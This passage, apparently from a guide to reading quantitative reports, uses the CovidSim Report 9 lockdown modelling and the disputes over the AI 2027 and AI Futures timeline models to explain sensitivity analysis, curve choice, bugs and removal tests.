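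The choice between doing nothing and locking down does not depend on this difference, because even 40,000 is less than a tenth of 510,000. Coveney told Nature that the model correctly showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. The difference would matter much more to someone weighing lockdown against its economic and social harms, which Report 9 deliberately left out.

The choice between mitigation and suppression is harder to assess. In their statement about sensitivity, Ferguson and colleagues did not mention how well distancing works or how quickly people isolate, which turned out to be two of the three inputs with the most influence on deaths under lockdown. Coveney's team fixed R0 and the thresholds within each scenario, so neither could appear in its ranking, and the team did not compare mitigation with suppression. Neither analysis therefore tested whether suppression would still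 be the better policy if people kept their distance much less than the modellers assumed.

Ferguson accepted most of the criticism. He told Nature that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March", and that the group had since started reporting the uncertainty in its inputs. The group used a simpler model, which it could run several times a week, for the decision to lock England down again in November 2020. Ferguson argued that modellers can describe uncertainty properly much more easily when each run takes little computing. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, thought the most reliable projections would need many runs of detailed models on the largest computers.

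Other replies concerned how much the government had relied on CovidSim. Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told Nature that the government compared several models. Report 9 was one of four papers behind the consensus statement that the government's modelling advisers issued on 16 March, and the other three used models with different structures. The advisers thought it very unlikely that isolation, quarantine and protecting vulnerable people would be enough to stop intensive care from being overwhelmed. They did not explain how they had weighed the four papers, so an outsider can't tell how much this conclusion depended on CovidSim.

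Ferguson also told the Science Museum Group that Imperial's eight COVID-19 models gave similar overall results, and told a UK Parliament committee that modelling groups disagreed mostly because they interpreted the data differently. If so, eight models built by one group might agree because they share an interpretation. But waiting for independent groups can delay estimates. According to an Imperial witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), this happened when the advisers insisted on comparable estimates from several groups. Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February 2020, and the advisers did not include estimates in their consensus statement until March.

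### Ranges, independence and the form of the model

An input's score depends on the range the analyst gives it. If a reader of the invented report finds the forty pages of evidence worthless and lets the 0.6 vary from 0.2 to 1.0, that input's first-order index rises from 0.05 to 0.41, although the formula and the baseline haven't changed. Ranges are often partly guesswork. In the South Korean study, the researchers assumed a range of 25% either side of the baseline for any parameter without reliable data. Coveney's team let one household contact rate vary by 20%, and acknowledged that it could as easily have chosen 15%. An analyst can also narrow a range on purpose to make the result look more certain. *Sensitivity auditing*, a wider review of how people use models in policy, includes checking for this.

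The standard calculations also treat the inputs as independent, as do the estimates that Tarantola and Saltelli (2011) recommend in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*. But inputs often move together. For example, a company that hides its AI system's dangers from outsiders may also be harder to stop. In the product example, suppose X1 and X2 always have the same value. Y is then the square of either input, so someone who knows one input knows Y exactly, and the first-order index of each rises from 0 to 1. The total-effect index of each falls from 1 to 0, because the other input already determines Y. A reader who saw only the total-effect indices would conclude that neither input matters.

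Finally, the analysis can't vary an assumption that isn't among its inputs. Britain's recorded deaths in 2020 rose well above most of the runs in both of Coveney's scenarios. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, and the real lockdown came a week later than any of the models assumed. CovidSim also had no care homes, where many people died, and no essential workers who had to keep going out. Changing its 19 inputs would not add them. For the same reason, varying the growth rate in a forecast of AI progress doesn't test whether the forecaster chose the right kind of curve.

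### Checking a result without the code

A reader can often rebuild a headline number from figures in the text. Ferguson and colleagues gave a fatality rate of 0.9% and expected 81% of the population to catch the virus. In a population of about 65 million, that gives 474,000 deaths, within 10% of the 510,000 from the full simulation. Modeling schools and workplaces in detail therefore had little effect on that number, although it was essential for comparing policies. The group's range for the fatality rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which would put the total between about 230,000 and 790,000 if deaths change in proportion. Varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 in the group's own runs gave only 410,000 to 550,000, so the fatality rate mattered more.

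A reader can also work backwards and calculate how wrong an input would have to be to change the conclusion. Under the best mitigation package, hospitals would need eight times the intensive-care beds they had. If the need for beds fell in proportion to the fatality rate, they would still need about three and a half times the beds they had at the lowest fatality rate in the range. Ferguson and colleagues also assumed, from early clinical reports, that 30% of hospital patients would need intensive care. That share would have to be below about 4% for the beds to be enough. Someone without access to the code could therefore have seen in March 2020 that the case against mitigation did not depend on the exact value of either number.

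The same arithmetic works for the earlier projection that time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, will grow from 40 hours to a working year in about 20 months. A reader unsure about the working-year target might consider anything from a month of work (167 hours) to five years (10,000 hours). Changing only the target gives 7 to 29 months, and changing only the doubling time, from 89 days to seven months, gives 16 to 40 months. The two bars in a tornado plot are about the same length, so a reader who wants a better estimate should question the target as carefully as the trend. Changing both together gives 6 to 56 months, and the plot would not show either extreme.

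## Can the shape of a curve settle a forecast before the data do?

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a kind of curve, and that choice can largely determine the answer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast of dates behind *AI 2027*, is a well-documented case because critics criticized its code in detail in 2025 and its authors replied at length. It estimates when the leading AI company will first have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The AI does not need to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

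One of their two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a target, though Lifland trusted the other method, benchmarks and gaps, more. The trend extension uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in 80% of attempts. The table gives their median inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
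|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings take a constant time | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |

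The doubling time is a compromise between the seven months METR had found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024, an estimate based on few models. Lifland's target is longer partly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work and its human testers were slower than top engineers. The simulation adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies may have better models than they have released. It also shortens the time to account for AI speeding up AI research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

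### A sum with a ceiling

On the exponential branch of the model, every doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months. On the superexponential branch the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. If T0 is the first doubling time, n doublings take

T0 + 0.9·T0 + 0.9²·T0 + … + 0.9^(n−1)·T0 = T0(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

With T0 = 4.5 months, this is 45(1 − 0.9^n). As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches but never exceeds 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, regardless of its starting value or the target length.

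Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

Lifland and Jurkovic described the curve in words, without giving an equation. Titotal worked one out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. The equation raises a bracketed term to the power ln 2 / ln 0.9. Titotal found that a date in 2030 makes that term negative, so the result is a complex number. Titotal accepted that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for choosing it.

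The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each target, leaving out AI speed-ups and the small adjustments.

| Start | Target | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months (250 hours) | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

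Making the target 80 times longer adds more than two years on the exponential branch, and making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds more than 13 years. The same changes add less than eight months and about 15 months, respectively, on the superexponential branch.

### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the code, had raised the problem with Lifland in online comments that spring. He noted that the ceiling is ten times the first doubling time, so the forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months for that doubling time gives a ceiling of 25 to 90 months. If up to 45% of runs must finish within a few years, those runs alone nearly determine the median. Johnson concluded that the forecast barely responded to how capable current AI is.

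A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. titotal reports that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. No evidence about current AI could support that peak, because an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do essentially nothing.

Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results. He then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably with very low starting horizons, because he had in effect tied the acceleration to whatever the current horizon was. In their full reply in December 2025, the authors argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, so that it falls to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. This fixes the test, since starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would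 take about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. But it also means the inputs depend on each other in a way the published code did not enforce.

Johnson is right about the early dates, but he went too far in saying that only the accelerating parts of the model meaningfully affected the headline. The median moved by about eight years in the Reddit test, and the first doubling time directly sets the ceiling. Titotal also objected that the forecast treated the 15 minutes as exactly known. Its authors replied that adding uncertainty would have little effect, and the formula supports this. If the true figure were half that, reaching the 1.5-month target would take 4.5 months more on the exponential branch and less than two months more on the superexponential one.

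The 10% matters much more. The horizon would reach 1.5 months after 36 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 24 months if each took 15% less. The April model used 10% in every superexponential run, and Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why they chose it. In May, Lifland replaced it with a range, which moved the median by only one month. The number could still matter, because a range makes some runs finish earlier and others later, and the two effects can largely cancel in the median.

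### The reasons for expecting acceleration

Lifland and Jurkovic offered four arguments for superexponential growth. Titotal disputed them all.

One argument, in a footnote, was that companies now release models sooner after training them. According to rumour, GPT-4 came out seven months after its training ended, and Grok 3 about one month after. Titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress. If two models come out 24 months apart, the first seven months after training and the second one month after, then their training finished 30 months apart. The forecasters agreed and marked the footnote as mistaken. They did not reduce the weight on the curve, and in December they said that 45% had been too low. So this argument was not a driving consideration, although a reader of the original text could not have known that.

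Another argument was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The formula makes the later doubling take about 63% as long as the earlier one. Titotal doubted that the later step is smaller for people, and doubted it even more for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks. Neither side had measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves wrote that it was unclear whether the comparison would carry over to AI.

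The third argument was METR's finding that doublings had sped up since 2024. Titotal answered that progress might have moved to a faster but steady rate, or that companies might have had a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, which METR had also suggested. Johnson objected that the model already included a separate speed-up from AI-assisted research. If that speed-up explains the faster doublings, using them to justify the curve as well counts the same evidence twice. Both objections are sound. The authors later agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and that they relied more on conceptual arguments.

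The last argument was that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential can never reach. In April the authors were unsure whether the horizon would become infinite under METR's definition, or how much that implied about the range they were forecasting. By December this argument was one of their two main ones.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, a test called a backcast. If the model describes how AI progress works, it should roughly reproduce the horizons of older systems. Titotal found that the superexponential branch didn't match METR's data at all and the exponential branch matched it loosely. The backcast also implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

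The cause was largely a bug. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor representing help from AI. In Lifland's median case, this multiplier rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, so that the halfway value would be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, giving √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. This overstated the help from AI going forwards and took the multiplier below 1 going backwards, as if AI had once slowed research.

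Fixing the bug made the superexponential backcast fit much better and the exponential one fit worse. The equation above is enough to roughly reproduce this comparison. GPT-3 came out 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimates GPT-3's 80% horizon at two seconds. The superexponential curve gives about four seconds for that date, and an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives about 0.14 seconds. The forecasters said they give such old systems less weight because METR measured them with a different kind of task.

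They also admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing. They wrote that they would have found the bug if they had run one. Titotal was therefore right that nobody had checked the model against the past, even though the corrected model passes the check.

### Rival curves

Passing a backcast is weak support for a curve if very different curves pass it too. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential curve, which came out with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon was a quadratic function of time. Each has three parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

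Titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving plausible reasons for ignoring some of the data, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential branch, with AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
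| Quadratic, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

The authors said they agreed with this part of the critique and liked it. The first two curves have since failed. In November 2026 the strongest models had a 50% horizon of about a working week and shorter 80% horizons.

More data have not settled the question. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's larger task set, compared four curves that fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month 50% horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. The quadratic reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, and the power law falls in between. The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a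 particular date, starting with an assumed range of dates that the data should narrow. The range hardly changed, so METR's measurements contained almost no information about when, or whether, such a date would come.

*AI 2027*'s superexponential branch is a curve of that kind. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post written after GPT-5's release, proposes a horizon proportional to a power of the time left before a singularity, by analogy with condensed matter physics. The equation derived above has the same form, with a power of −6.58 and 45 months left before the singularity. Two different lines of reasoning can therefore lead to the same family of curves, and the horizon data are a weak test of either. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026, mainly to estimate when growth would begin to slow.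 The longest horizon was about five hours that January and had grown to a working week by November, so there is no sign of a ceiling yet.

The newest measurements matter most for telling these curves apart, but they are also the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that analysis choices affect the results more as the strongest models approach the limits of the task set. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and correcting it lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. Such an error makes a steady trend appear to accelerate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that a systematic error in the estimated times for longer tasks could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

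METR's latest doubling time fits both a superexponential curve and a steady exponential. From April 2025 to November 2026, the superexponential branch without AI speed-ups has about 5.4 doublings in just under 20 months, or one every 3.6 months on average. METR's November figure for recent models is also 3.6 months. But its first paper had already found 3.5 months for models since 2024, so a steady exponential at about that rate fits equally well. The next doubling should take about 2.5 months on the superexponential branch and 3.6 on the exponential. Counted from April 2025, the superexponential reaches Jurkovic's target, a 1.5-month horizon, after 29 months, and the exponential reaches it after 36. For Lifland's target, a 10-year horizon, the figures are 37 and 59 months, so the choice of shape matters much more there.

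### What the authors changed and what they kept

The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a scheme for rewarding useful criticism. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They called the change substantial but normal in a young field, and said 2027 was still plausible.

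Most of the delay came from parts of the model other than the curve. The May update added 18 months, and its largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13. Fixing the interpolation bug added nine. Both changes concern how much AI helps with AI research. The changes to the superexponential branch together added about six months but did not reduce its role. In the updated version, only 25% of runs start on that branch, but most of the rest can switch to it as the horizon grows. Titotal calculated that about 90% would eventually do so.

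The authors defended the curve with two arguments. In the first, a task's length is the time people need for it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. They measured progress in effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally good AI with today's methods. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to train an AI with an infinite horizon, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

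As a test case, they imagined human programmers working 100 times faster. If these programmers always performed the same way, they would finish every task in time. If luck played a part, they could use the extra time for about 100 attempts. A 2% chance of success per attempt would then give them a more than 80% chance of succeeding overall, provided they could recognise a success. The authors thought an infinite horizon likely but not certain.

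METR also thinks there is a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow superexponentially. One commenter observed that this argument may only restate a belief that highly capable AI will arrive, since anyone who holds that belief must expect an exponential trend to speed up eventually. The argument supports a speed-up at some unspecified date, but not specifically one that begins at a horizon of 15 minutes and makes each doubling take 10% less time.

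The second argument is that later doublings need less progress because the skills they require should carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. This gives a reason for the curve's direction and some idea of where the bend should begin. From experience with coding projects, Lifland guessed that acceleration would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Lifland estimated the difficulty of each doubling without checking what the estimates implied for the formula, and then found that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons.

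That admission matters because the forecast depends heavily on where the bend starts. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and only then does each doubling take 10% less time than the last, the horizon takes 44 months to reach 1.5 months, compared with 45 on the exponential branch and 29 on the superexponential one. It takes about 60 months to reach ten years, compared with 37 on the superexponential branch. So someone can accept both arguments and still reject most of the reduction in time that the curve produces. The authors looked for another simple function that matched Lifland's intuitions better but did not find one.

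Their later model keeps the same kind of curve. According to METR, changing how fast the doublings speed up in this model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on which value is right. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that removing an 8% reduction per doubling moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

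### Whether readers could tell

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* still has the original April wording. Its summary describes the method as extending the trend METR had established, but doesn't mention that up to 45% of the probability was on a curve that leaves this trend and becomes infinite within a few years. The table of inputs included the probabilities and the 10% rule, so the paper disclosed the assumption, but not how much depended on it. A reader would have had to calculate the 45-month ceiling from two numbers in that table.

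Lifland told Johnson that he had not meant to hide the curve, which an expandable box in the story also mentioned, and accepted that it should have been more prominent. The May update, which became public in June, added charts of the forecast with and without the curve. In the updated models, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was roughly 25% to 40%. Lifland said that someone certain that the trend had no built-in acceleration should give a significantly lower probability, though still more than 10%. This removal test confirms that the curve was a driving consideration for the claim that 2027 was plausible, though not the only one. In December the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

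The remaining disagreement was about whether to publish such a model. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on models with neither strong conceptual support nor validation against data, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to start law school is assuming something about when AI might do lawyers' work, even if they refuse to put a number on it. They thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone, and that others could criticise and improve the model. They agreed that plans should be robust, but said this must include working if AI advances quickly.

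The authors have a good case for publishing, because outsiders could work out the ceiling from the table of inputs and use the public code to run the nanosecond test and show that the speed-up formula was faulty. But that doesn't make the median independent evidence for an early date. Johnson had no objection to publishing models like this one, but asked authors to begin with the assumptions that constrain the result and show what happens when they change. In April 2025, that would have meant giving the median with and without the superexponential branch next to the headline.

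## Which parts of a report can be removed without changing its result?

A removal test means deleting one argument, dataset or model part and checking whether the conclusion changes, for example by showing a forecast with and without one of its curves. Sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that a model uses, while a removal test also works on graphs, expert quotations and whole chapters, and can show that a part has no connection to the result.

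1. Write down the exact figure to test, such as a median date, and list everything the report offers in support of it: datasets, fitted curves, graphs, arguments and adjustments.
2. Trace each item to the figure. With code, find the variable that holds the item and follow it to the output. Without code, look for the sentence in which a later step uses the item.
3. Delete the item, or replace it with whatever the authors would have used without it.
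4. Recompute the figure.

In the invented report, the risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%, and one sentence supports the 0.4. Removing the third step can mean deleting the 0.4 or deleting only that sentence. Deleting the 0.4 tests the step in the argument and gives 30%, which is the risk if nobody ever stops the system. Deleting only the sentence tests the evidence for the step. A reader then has to guess the factor, and a guess of 0.5 gives 15%.

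If no chain of calculations leads from an item to the figure, removing the item can't change the result when the figure is recomputed. The item may still have influenced the authors when they chose another number by hand, and only they can say how much.

### A fitted curve that the simulation never used

*AI 2027*'s benchmarks-and-gaps method, the one Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI would saturate it, meaning reach a score of 1.5, their figure for the best human. From that date, the simulation extends the time horizon until AI can reliably do coding projects that take people about half a month. It then adds several gaps, such as the step up to more complex codebases, each estimated directly in months. Finally, it shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research.

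The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when the benchmark would saturate. titotal checked the code and found that no function used the RE-Bench data. Each forecaster had instead entered a range for the saturation date by hand.

| Source of the saturation date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
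| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Deleting the curve therefore doesn't change the simulation's output. A reader could have worked this out without the code, because one curve can't produce different dates for two forecasters.

At first titotal also claimed that the write-up left out the saturation parameter, and called the omission a falsehood. The parameter was in a table in the RE-Bench section. In a correction, titotal apologised but maintained that the write-up implied the simulation used the curve.

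The December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* points out that the write-up had listed both forecasters' dates, which differed from the curve's. The write-up had also explained that the dates were adjusted because no AI had set a new record on RE-Bench in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast. The response accepts that this wasn't fully clear, and the explanation was reworded. It also defends adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, and Lifland in particular thought the curve understated the uncertainty.

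Lifland's wider interval fits that explanation, but Jurkovic's does not. A curve that is too fast gives dates that are too early, yet both ends of Jurkovic's interval are earlier than the curve's. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" the inputs, which may be true, but the numbers in the simulation came from the forecasters' judgement.

The write-up also included a robustness check on the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that the other limits they tried, from 1.75 to 2.25, made little difference. Those limits are all above the target of 1.5, and titotal noted that the curve would never reach the target with a limit of 1.4. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons for a high limit, including the scores that human testers had already achieved. But the check could only show that the date when the curve reached the target was stable,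 and the simulation didn't use that date.

The date the forecasters typed in did matter, because every later step starts from it. Moving it by a year would move the arrival of the superhuman coder by roughly a year. titotal argued that the RE-Bench stage was pointless, since METR's measurements already gave a time horizon to start from in 2025. The forecasters basically agreed, attributed the stage to a lack of time, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

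The tester has to choose carefully which figure to compare. In another of titotal's comparisons, removing the research speed-ups from Lifland's version of this method left the most likely arrival date unchanged but moved the median four years later. Someone who checked only the most likely date would have concluded that the speed-ups were unimportant.

### A graph that did not come from the model

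*AI 2027* explained its early date in a side note with a graph of rising time horizons. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph that included results for newer AI systems. Alexander described the new results as support for one of the team's predictions, while Kokotajlo called them consistent with the forecast but said it was far too early to tell.

The graph's curve did not appear in the simulation code, and Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced it. A careful reader could have suspected this from the caption, which said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse.

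Well after the critique, the authors found that the curve didn't match its caption either. Their code had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. They apologised for the bug and agreed that they should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the graph more clearly. They also compared the curve with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and found that it was at the edge of the runs' range in 2025 and ended in a similar place.

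They thought titotal had exaggerated the problem, though. They said they had never presented the graph as the model's output, and that most people who saw it on social media wouldn't have known a timelines model existed. They added that the mistake had understated their case, because a typical run of the model gave lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did, and the new AI systems would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates when compared with that run. The point about speed is fair, but they acknowledged that the new results mostly concerned how fast horizons were doubling. The disputed assumption was that the doublings would keep getting faster.

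Deleting the graph would not have changed any date in the forecast, but it could well have changed what readers believed. People who had seen only the graph had no other way to judge whether new AI systems were confirming the forecast.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. The model predicts when AI will automate coding, then when AI will automate the rest of AI research, and how quickly AI will improve itself after that.

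The model measures progress in effective compute. For coding, it uses METR's trend to relate effective compute to time horizon. It then extends this relation to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. Next, the model draws an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve matches the estimated help from today's AI and reaches 100% at the effective compute an AC requires. As the share rises, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

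The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research. Reaching it depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AIs gradually replace the human researchers they surpass. After that, the pace of progress depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, then with Lifland's median parameters each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster.

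This model uses the time horizon only to estimate the effective compute that an AC needs. The developers said they would have liked to estimate this in other ways too but ran out of time. They replaced the time-horizon anchor in August 2026. In their sensitivity analysis, some parameters mattered much more than others, and they made the five most influential the main sliders on the model's website.

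One of these sliders sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, gives a range of 2028 to 2049 for the AC's arrival, depending on this parameter. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress in effective compute, while at 0.92, Lifland's median, each takes 8% less than the one before.

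The effect is so large because Lifland's AC needs a horizon of about 125 working years, which is 19 doublings from half an hour. Together, these doublings require 19 times as much progress as the first one if the value is 1, and about 10 times as much if it is 0.92. If the first doubling takes five and a half months, as Lifland estimated, all 19 take nearly nine years at a value of 1 and about four and a half years at 0.92. In the model, growth in computing power and staff also slows down, so any doublings left for the 2030s take even longer.

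Kokotajlo considers 125 years far more than an AC needs and uses a lower figure. With his parameters, removing the acceleration delays the AC by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumes that horizons keep doubling every four months or so, as they had recently, he gets 2030. Removing the acceleration can therefore delay the AC by two decades or by one year, depending on the other parameters.

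### The same question with eight parameters

Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, thought time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value. Kwa spent about 15 hours building a simpler model, which amounts to removing many parts at once.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| What sets the pace of automation | the time horizon an AC needs | the share of AI research already automated, and how fast it rises |
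| Accelerating time horizons | yes | no time horizon at all |
| Research taste | a separate skill | not separate |
| Full automation of coding | possible | approached but never reached |

Two equations describe the model:

rate of software improvement = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of those has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation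 rises as effective compute grows.

Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation of AI research as late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 later in the text. In the sensitivity analysis, only β and v had large effects. The division of credit between labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. The date would fall after 2036 only if β were high and automation were slow.

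A reader can check the importance of v by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, from fivefold growth in software efficiency and 2.6-fold growth in computing power. Kwa gave a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v. With the middle of both ranges and a constant pace, automation reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. With the fastest value of v it does so at the end of 2028, and with the slowest in the spring of 2034. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives to research, the growing difficulty of improvements and the slowdown that Kwa expected in computing power after 2029. The date is still within about a year of the full model's, so the result depends mainly on how far automation is from 99% and how fast it is increasing.

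Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the two models shows that a forecast can reach a date in the early 2030s without 33 parameters, a time horizon or a theory of research taste. It also makes the shift to 2049 easier to understand. Kwa's model gives 2032 without any acceleration in time horizons because it also has no 125-year target. The acceleration matters so much in the larger model because that target is so distant.

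The agreement between the two models is much weaker evidence that the early 2030s are right. Kwa took the parameter values from "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", and chose a path for computing power after 2030 that approximates the larger model's. Both models use the same kind of equation for software progress and an S-curve for automation. If the S-curve is wrong, for instance because the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first, both dates are too early. Kwa suggested improving the estimate of v by repeatedly studying how much AI speeds people up and by comparing older and newer AI systems. But Kwa thought a test against the past was probably not feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

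Kwa called three of the assumptions deliberately conservative, but noted that the way the model combines labour and computing power tends to produce earlier dates. One of the AI Futures Model's developers objected that Kwa's model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that a personal forecast would be more uncertain than the model's output.

### Adjustments made by judgement

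The AI Futures Model's developers also adjust its output by hand to get their all-things-considered forecasts. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a median of late 2030 for the AC, which he moved to mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Because he published both sets of figures, anyone can remove the adjustment by using the model's original figures, though judging whether it is justified takes more effort.

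One of Lifland's two main reasons was that the model probably has unknown limitations and mistakes. His experience with the 2025 forecast supports this. He had put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when his preferred method gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. But mistakes can also make a forecast too late. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* mentions an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which correcting some parameters moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030. Together, the two cases give little reason to expect the next mistake to shift a forecast in a particular direction.

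His other reason was that the model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would delay the AC a bit. Someone who knows how AI companies obtain data could argue with that. In the announcement, Lifland gave one total for both reasons, and a supplement listed every adjustment he had considered.

Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from 2029 to 2030. He wanted to err on the side of caution, and suspected that the recent speed-up came partly from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain. His reasons for an earlier date were a strong intuition that the AC was less than five years away, and private information. Readers can examine the argument about reinforcement learning but not the private information. He also wrote that he was mostly following the model over his intuitions. If so, the model drove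 his new date, whereas his own judgement had set the year in *AI 2027*.

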